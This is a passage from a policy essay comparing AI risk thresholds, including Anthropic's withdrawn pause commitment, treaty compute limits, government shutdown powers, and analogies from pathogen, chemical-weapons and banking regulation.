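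The escape clause is only a partial answer, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold first, and Mowshowitz points out that the company is now willing to cross first. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded that many staff had made the old commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, which he called poor judgement. He also said that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of the change.

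Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Outsiders can rely less on a pause that a company may choose than on one it has promised, because they can't know in advance what would trigger it.

### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic had three options. Pausing as promised would have put the company behind its rivals. Keeping the promise but using the escape clause would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, dropping the promise openly, along with more transparency about models that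 only Anthropic's staff can use.

They still see the loss of the pause as a real drawback, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and a report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and explains why it is proceeding anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the openness, and note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside reviewers can criticise the company but can't stop it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for instance, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

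### What failed

Anthropic had less trouble with its level 3 safeguards, which it switched on despite ambiguous evidence, so unclear thresholds were not the whole problem. Ambiguity did the most damage where crossing a threshold could mean a pause, because it gave the company room to avoid declaring that it had crossed one.

The difficulty of acting alone explains more of the change. No company can easily defend its model weights against a determined state, or stop for years while its rivals continue. But Anthropic dropped its promise before any rival had forced it to. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation, the usual solution to such problems.

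The promise was also easy to withdraw, because Anthropic's board could approve a new policy and the main penalty was public anger. The pressure to withdraw it may grow now that the company answers to shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic believes it needs to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, crossing the research threshold would signal business success as well as danger. He expects leading companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold, so the company's judgment would decide the outcome in both cases.

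A law could bind every company under its authority and stop them from rewriting the rule, but it would not make a crossing easier to recognise. Thomas therefore counts it as one benefit of the failed experiment that companies discovered how hard it is to specify precise thresholds years ahead, before any government had written those thresholds into law. Karnofsky adds that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. But as Mowshowitz replies, that is also a reason to keep the promises, since every safeguard a company stops promising becomes harder for a government to require.

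## Red lines, hazard levels and emergency powers set by governments

Governments can use a threshold to prohibit whatever lies beyond it, to add duties at each level of a graded scale, or to let officials stop a model in an emergency. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training have to find the training run before it ends. A graded scale leaves examiners time to test the model. In an emergency, officials may have to issue an order within hours, on whatever evidence they have.

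### Prohibitions

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. They will very probably miss that date. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons, along with a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, during its G20 presidency.

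Some bans would be hard to verify even if every government signed them. A ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch needs no capability test, but to verify it, other states would have to find out how a secret command system works. A ban on large training runs is easier to state precisely, which is why several draft treaties use training compute to set their limits.

Ruiloba Portilla summarises three compute thresholds in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare any run above 10²² FLOP, get approval for it and accept oversight. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. This would cover modifications that the EU's one-third rule misses. If OpenAI used close to 10 percent of GPT-4o's compute for o1's reasoning training, that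 stage used almost 40 times MIRI's post-training limit.

Other proposals set the ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two others, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban it above 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵. The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, which is MIRI's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been illegal under MIRI's treaty but could have had a licence under the two most permissive plans. People who agree that superintelligence is the danger can disagree this much about the threshold because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build one.

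Those two plans also limit how fast a computing facility may run, which gives inspectors lead time. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a facility would need more than three years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned. *Keep the Future Human* allows ten times that speed, which would shorten the time to about four months.

A speed limit works only at facilities that inspectors know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden ones is the part of a treaty most likely to fail. Satellites can usually identify a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The table combines these findings with the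 chip speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips at the site | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | About 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely | About a month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is hard to hide | 7 hours | About 10 months |

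A ban set at a low threshold leaves a wider margin of safety, but a cheater could break it at a site that looks like any other building. A higher threshold is easier to police today, but it would have to come down as algorithms improved, and inspectors would then face the same problem.

The satellite figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Governments could also make the search easier by tracking every new chip from the factory, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would then only have to look for chips made before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far might remain impossible to trace to an owner. They don't cover how governments would respond after finding a violation, and any trigger needs such a response.

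Some AI companies now discuss prohibitions too. A section heading in Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. The document's summary more cautiously asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether some capabilities should be off-limits, and for "graduated boundaries" on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, with stronger safeguards and limits as their autonomy and capability increase. This is mostly a graded scale, with a possible ban at the top.

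### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal that names no author, would have the government define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The standards agency NIST would do this jointly with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them and would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

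The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. According to the proposal, without a shared scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts can't easily decide who is liable. The proposal would also replace the companies' differing cyber thresholds with a single set.

The comparison with nuclear power makes the measurement sound easier than it is. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. For AI, the agencies would have to define levels of capability within six months, when companies with years of experience still can't tell whether their models have crossed their own thresholds. The agencies could meet the deadline by describing the levels in general terms, but examiners would then have to decide what counts as "meaningful" help to an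 attacker. Even so, the examiners would have no stake in the product and would see every company's models.

Outsiders can also check how officials use a government scale only if it is public. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and says outsiders can't tell, among other things, which models it covers. A company that has seen the framework may know what the government expects of it, but the public can't tell whether a model escaped scrutiny because it was safe or because the framework didn't apply to it.

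The UK has no statutory scale. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps, the first of which is that the UK has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee thinks the government should make this decision and be accountable to Parliament for it. The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. This doesn't guarantee that it will get access to models before release, or that anything will be done when it and a company disagree about a model's safety.

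### Powers to stop a model

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed 18 days later.

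The government acted about a day after security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. It isn't clear whether anyone independent checked the finding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The legal basis was weak as well. The government relied on export law, although it is unsettled whether a foreigner using a model on an American server receives an export, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks. The Pentagon had also been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March, so some observers could suspect retaliation. Rasser argues that whatever the government's motive, and even if its technical evidence was good, it had no trusted process for assessing that evidence and no milder remedy to use. He wants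 Congress to create a security review agency that has emergency powers designed for AI and is protected from political and industry pressure.

Lawmakers and companies have proposed several purpose-built powers. The table draws on Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

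| Power | Who gives the order | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Export order, used in June 2026 | US Commerce Department | A security concern that the letter did not specify |
| Bipartisan bill in Congress, July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Officials deem the system capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | US Commerce Department | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake |
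| California's recommendations, November 2026 | State officials | A dangerous system that its developer refuses to contain |

California's condition, the developer's refusal to act, is the easiest to observe, although officials would still have to judge that the system was dangerous. The power would also let the developer, which usually knows most about how to contain its own model, act first.

A four-person expert panel, which Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, recommended that developers of large systems be made to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his September order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to have this ability. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that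 its successor, SB 53, was weaker on this point as amended in 2025, because it required developers only to disclose whether they had the ability.

The panel would also cut the time developers in California have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. A power to order an immediate shutdown is of little use if officials learn of the danger two weeks late.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would give the state a figure to monitor. But a company could easily avoid the definition by having one employee approve each new design and arguing that a human was still involved. Microsoft's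 wording, "without meaningful human oversight", closes that loophole, but someone would still have to decide what counts as meaningful.

None of this was law by early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a separate proposed ballot measure would create a commission that could delay some increases in AI capability and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

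The Commons committee lists Britain's lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps. But American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so a British order might not reach the developer. One proposed amendment to UK law instead targets data centres, according to TechRound. Operators would need the technical means to obey a shutdown order and would take part in emergency exercises. They would get notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. An order would reach a foreign company's model running in Britain, but not the same model running elsewhere. No shutdown order can recall a model that people have already downloaded, which is why the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

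China has approached the problem through emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

### Whether a plain ban lasts longer

Supporters of red lines argue that a plain prohibition is harder to erode than a graded rule. Under a graded rule, a company can dispute which level a model has reached, which safeguards that level requires and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under a ban, the only question is whether someone has broken it. Anthropic's history gives this argument some support, since the company narrowed its security requirement for insiders in the same month that it activated the level to which the requirement applied.

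Anthropic's promise to pause is the best counterexample from the same history. It was the plainest part of the company's policy, but the company still dropped it for fear of falling behind its rivals. A treaty or statute would be harder to withdraw, but states would face similar pressure if they believed a rival was cheating. The proposed bans on training are also less plain than they look, because governments would have to negotiate each reduction in the number.

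Critics say that a vague trigger either never fires or fires whenever officials want it to. The outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. If officials must prove that a model could cause a catastrophe, they may never be able to act, since even the developers' own tests have not proved that a model crossed a capability threshold. If officials need only "deem" it capable, they can act on a rumour or a grudge. The June order came close to the second case. Judges may not correct this either. In a lecture published by LawAI, the speaker predicts that AI crises will justify broad presidential action, because American courts have deferred to presidents in emergencies since the Civil War.

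A compute limit avoids the vagueness of capability thresholds but tracks danger poorly. A law that uses capability thresholds can instead limit officials' discretion by specifying who decides, what they must show, how long an order lasts and who hears an appeal. Microsoft suggests that legislatures grant such powers in advance and that officials first demand information, testing and safeguards before restricting a developer's access to computing power.

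The longer an order halts a model, the more evidence officials should need. Suppose that a halt costs $10 million a day and would avert a $10 billion catastrophe, perhaps because engineers could fix a flaw in the meantime. By the cost-to-loss rule, a three-day halt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.3 percent, an 18-day halt if it is above 1.8 percent, and a year's halt if it is above 36.5 percent. A law could therefore let officials halt a model for a few days on weak evidence, but require them to persuade an independent judge before extending the order.

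## Lists and functional definitions in biological and chemical control

A law that lets officials halt a dangerous AI model has to define what counts as dangerous. Regulators of pathogens and toxic chemicals have dealt with the same problem for decades, mainly with two kinds of rules. A list-based rule applies to named items, such as the anthrax bacterium or the nerve agent sarin. A function-based rule applies to anything with an effect or purpose that the rule describes. A list is easy to follow, but someone has to keep adding to it. A functional definition can cover a new hazard from the day it is created, but people may disagree about whether a particular hazard fits the definition.

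### Named organisms and described experiments

The US Select Agent list names roughly 60 organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Health and agriculture officials decide what goes on it and must review it at least every two years. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed organism must register, accept inspections and have the government vet everyone with access. The rules cover toxins only above set quantities, so a lead researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, without registering.

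A laboratory manager can check within minutes whether these rules apply. But officials have to add each new hazard to the list, which can take years. The SARS virus spread internationally in 2003, but US officials didn't list it until 2012.

A list of organisms also misses experiments that make an unlisted organism dangerous. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council therefore proposed extra review for seven kinds of experiment, defined by their effects. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, make it more contagious, enable it to infect new species, help it evade detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

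The US government's 2012 policy on dangerous research required special review only if a project used one of 15 listed agents and scientists could expect it to have one of seven described effects. This kept the number of reviews small, but it left out every organism that wasn't on the list.

A 2024 policy covered more agents and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, added research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, which officials had previously overseen separately. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

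### The US move to a functional ban

Officials missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a "risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are similar to the effects proposed in 2004, with additions such as recreating an extinct pathogen.

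The ban also covers mirror organisms, which would not be on a list of known pathogens. These are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The lead researcher first decides whether a project falls under the policy, and must confirm the decision in writing. If the project could potentially produce a banned outcome, the researcher and a panel of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. A national review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. "Potentially" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

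Once research is under way, a researcher whose work may have become the banned kind must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report such work, both the researcher and the institution can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Each year, the review body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their projects are outside the policy, so a wrong statement has at most a one in four chance of being selected.

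Even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

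The projects paused under the 2025 order give some support to the worry about strictness. Huxiu reports 40 such projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. One of the seven outcomes is making a biological agent resistant to useful drugs, which could describe many experiments on treatable diseases. Only the condition about serious consequences to society limits this outcome, and reviewers may interpret that condition differently. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

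The ban applies only to federally funded work, but institutions that receive federal money must also assess and report their other research. Purely computational research is exempt in most cases, even if it designs new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes making such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects.

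The new policy leaves the Select Agent rules in force, so US laboratories now work under both a list and a functional definition. A laboratory must register a listed organism even if its experiments are routine. A federally funded laboratory must also consider what its experiments on unlisted organisms could produce.

US biosafety rules have also used a laboratory technique as a trigger. For nearly 50 years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the guidelines to all biohazards and to reduce the burden on low-risk research. A dangerous natural virus would be covered even if nobody had altered its genes, while harmless genetic engineering would face fewer requirements.

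### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, so a customer might obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without handling the virus. Scientists demonstrated the risk in 2002 by building poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe US practice since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and government.

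In November 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that anyone receiving federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, and verify the customer. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

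The standards agency NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. Similarity checks compare an order with known dangerous sequences, so someone might get past the checks by redesigning a sequence to look different but keep its function. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also recommends building on NIST's capability-based benchmarks and keeping the rules adaptable to new technology.

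The customer check provides a second defence. Under earlier federal guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers were already supposed to verify that anyone receiving a dangerous sequence was legitimate. A supplier can therefore sell the same DNA to a vaccine laboratory and refuse it to a stranger with no plausible use for it. The check also gives suppliers a chance to stop a suspicious buyer whose order has passed the sequence check.

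Screening does little good if a buyer can go to a company that doesn't do it. The new policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and public information should not make it easy to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. If exactly 80 percent screened perfectly, an attacker choosing a supplier at random would have a one in five chance of avoiding the check, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid it every time.

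### Chemicals defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, combines a list with a functional definition. The list has three schedules of toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses.

The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty (OPCW, 2019). The definition comes from the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose the treaty allows.

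The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that the type and quantity of a chemical must fit its peaceful purpose. A laboratory might be able to justify a small sample of a toxic chemical for medical research, but not a tonne. The quantity can therefore be evidence of intent, even though the treaty sets no single limit for all chemicals.

Chlorine shows why the treaty needs this definition. Water companies and factories use it in large amounts, so routinely inspecting everyone who has it would be a huge task. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's schedules, but Chemistry World points out that using it as a weapon in Syria still violated the treaty.

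### The Novichok case

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but didn't try to add them to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other countries to a new kind of weapon. So a public list can be incomplete because officials don't want to reveal what they know.

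In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. His daughter and two police officers were also poisoned. That summer, a woman in a nearby town died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Adding them to Schedule 1 had the benefit of requiring governments to declare sites that made them, describe planned work each year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that made less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine would be exempt.

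The treaty's members then had to agree on what to list. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two broad families of Novichoks, while Russia proposed a much narrower version of those families along with some other chemicals. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the broad version covered about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, even without counting some variations, and that the Russian version of the two families covered seven.

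The broad version made it harder to escape the rule by slightly changing a molecule, but critics said it might include chemicals that weren't very toxic. A list with entries this broad is close to a functional definition. Such a list is also harder to use, since people without training in chemistry may not be able to tell whether a substance is on it.

In November 2019, the members approved the broad families and most of Russia's other proposals. The change, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Governments did not have to declare sites they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks had been developed.

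In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the amendment left out another known family of Novichoks. That August, less than three months after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an unlisted Novichok whose structure combined elements of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, though the schedules remain useful for inspections.

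The general purpose criterion again covered the attack but didn't establish who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to clarify four points. Kelle reports that Russia sent a long set of documents that did not address the countries' concerns. They could have requested a challenge inspection, but it might not have identified the attacker and would have deepened the political conflict.

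### When the definition is disputed

Navalny survived the 2020 poisoning but died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments said he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia rejected the accusation and argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

The treaty's wording gives little support to that argument. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally fall under the convention (*Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*). Whether it does depends on why someone made or used it. A government accused of an attack can therefore dispute the facts, the intent and the scope of the treaty.

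The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) compares two treaties that cover the toxin. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention uses a broad functional definition, prohibiting toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no system for verifying compliance. A country can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The five governments took their case to the OPCW instead, because it can investigate.

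The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so most toxins fall outside routine declarations and inspections. The OPCW can investigate an alleged attack with an unlisted toxin, but its inspectors are less likely to discover preparations for such an attack.

### Quantities at chemical sites

Accident rules for chemical plants add threshold quantities to the list of substances, because a tank of chlorine is more dangerous than a bottle. The EU's Seveso rules set two thresholds for each dangerous substance. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25.

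A lower-tier site must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. By default, inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

The rules name some substances individually and cover others through hazard categories, such as acute toxicity or flammability. A company that introduces a new chemical must classify its hazards, and the category determines the threshold, so regulators don't have to add every new product by name.

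The rules also add up smaller amounts of similar hazards. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, whose lower threshold is 50 tonnes. Neither amount reaches its own threshold, but the operator must add the fractions:

6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1

The total is above 1, so the site enters the lower tier. This catches a danger that separate thresholds would miss, though only within a single site.

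A US programme that began in 2007 to protect chemical sites from terrorists used quantities differently. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to send information to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. The quantity determined only which sites had to report, so operators could not tell from it what security the government would eventually require.

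Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. Officials could no longer require sites to report their chemicals or accept inspections, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before.

### Why the designs work better together

| Design | Who decides | Whether people know if it covers them | How it covers a new hazard | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Officials or treaty members, in advance | Usually, though broad chemical families require expertise | Someone must add it | Registration, declarations and routine inspections |
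| Functional definition | Researchers, reviewers or investigators, case by case | Often only after a review | It can apply immediately | Expert judgment or an investigation of intent |
| Quantity threshold | Officials, in advance | Yes, if they know what they hold | Through a hazard category or a new entry | Stock records and site visits |

A regulator with only a list can run cheap, predictable checks but must treat an unlisted weapon as legal until someone adds it. A regulator with only a functional definition can treat that weapon as illegal immediately, but must examine far more cases individually and may have no routine way of finding it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the schedules determine where inspectors are sent, and the general purpose criterion determines what is prohibited.

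A rule's coverage also depends on how it combines a list with a functional definition. The 2012 US policy applied only to projects that involved both a listed agent and a described effect, so it missed research that produced such an effect with an unlisted agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a weapon even if none of its ingredients is on a schedule. The US approach saves reviewers' time, but the treaty's approach protects much better against new hazards.

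Anthropic's safety levels and the proposed US hazard levels for AI both borrow from biology. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it will study and can look it up before work begins. An AI developer can only use a list of dangerous capabilities to decide what to test for, and must then run the tests to find out whether the model has them.

Quantities are also a better guide to danger at a chemical plant than in AI training. If a company cuts its chlorine stock from 12 tonnes to 9 to avoid the Seveso rules, less chlorine can escape in an accident. If a developer cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold, better algorithms can make up for the reduction.

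## Size limits and capital triggers in financial regulation

US financial regulators have used numerical triggers for more than fifty years, long enough to show how people behave near a threshold and whether it gives warning in time. Banks must report cash payments above a set amount. Banks come under stricter supervision when they grow past a set size, and regulators must step in when a bank's capital falls below a set level.

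### Cash reports and split payments

Since 1972, US banks have had to report customers who deposit or withdraw more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A bank clerk can apply the rule without deciding whether the customer is a criminal. But a criminal who knows the rule can stay under the limit by depositing $27,000 in drug money as $9,000 on each of three days.

In 1986, Congress made it an offence to split payments to avoid a report. In 1987, the Treasury required banks to add up related cash transactions over each business day, including those at different branches and cash machines, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). In 1992, Congress authorised a separate duty to report suspected illicit activity, including cash deposits that seem designed to stay just below the threshold.

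The duty to report suspicions is a functional rule, and it can catch the three $9,000 deposits that the daily total misses. The fixed threshold helps it work, because a run of deposits just under $10,000 looks suspicious only if customers have a reason to stay below that figure.

Adding up payments is difficult because a clerk can't know in the morning whether a customer will return in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record who makes each payment of $500 or more. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties. Investigators told GAO that such large combined reports can make it harder to trace the money.

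The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90 percent. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million reports in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of them through the government's main database.

The unopened reports may still have been useful, since nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. Nearly all the agencies with direct access told GAO they used the reports and considered them important. But Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that nobody has produced data showing that $10,000 is the right figure.

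Officials have been slow to reconsider the $10,000 threshold. Congress ordered a review due by January 2022, and the Treasury still hadn't delivered it in July 2024. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that members of Congress pushed for a higher threshold in July 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise it and might also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). Doubling the threshold would have removed 65 percent of cash reports in 2018, according to government figures that GAO published in 2020.

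### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, it raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed then relaxed many requirements for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

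Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion. They were set to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

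In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure partly on the bank's board and managers, who had not managed its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they found.

The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. The Fed measured size as an average over four quarters, then gave a growing bank more time before each new duty began. The company passed $100 billion in 2020, but its first Fed stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession, wasn't due until 2024. A bank that triples every two years grows about fivefold in three, so duties that take effect after three years may be designed for a much smaller bank.

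The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws could have the same problem, because a company could build a dangerous model before earning much revenue.

### How far the higher threshold was to blame

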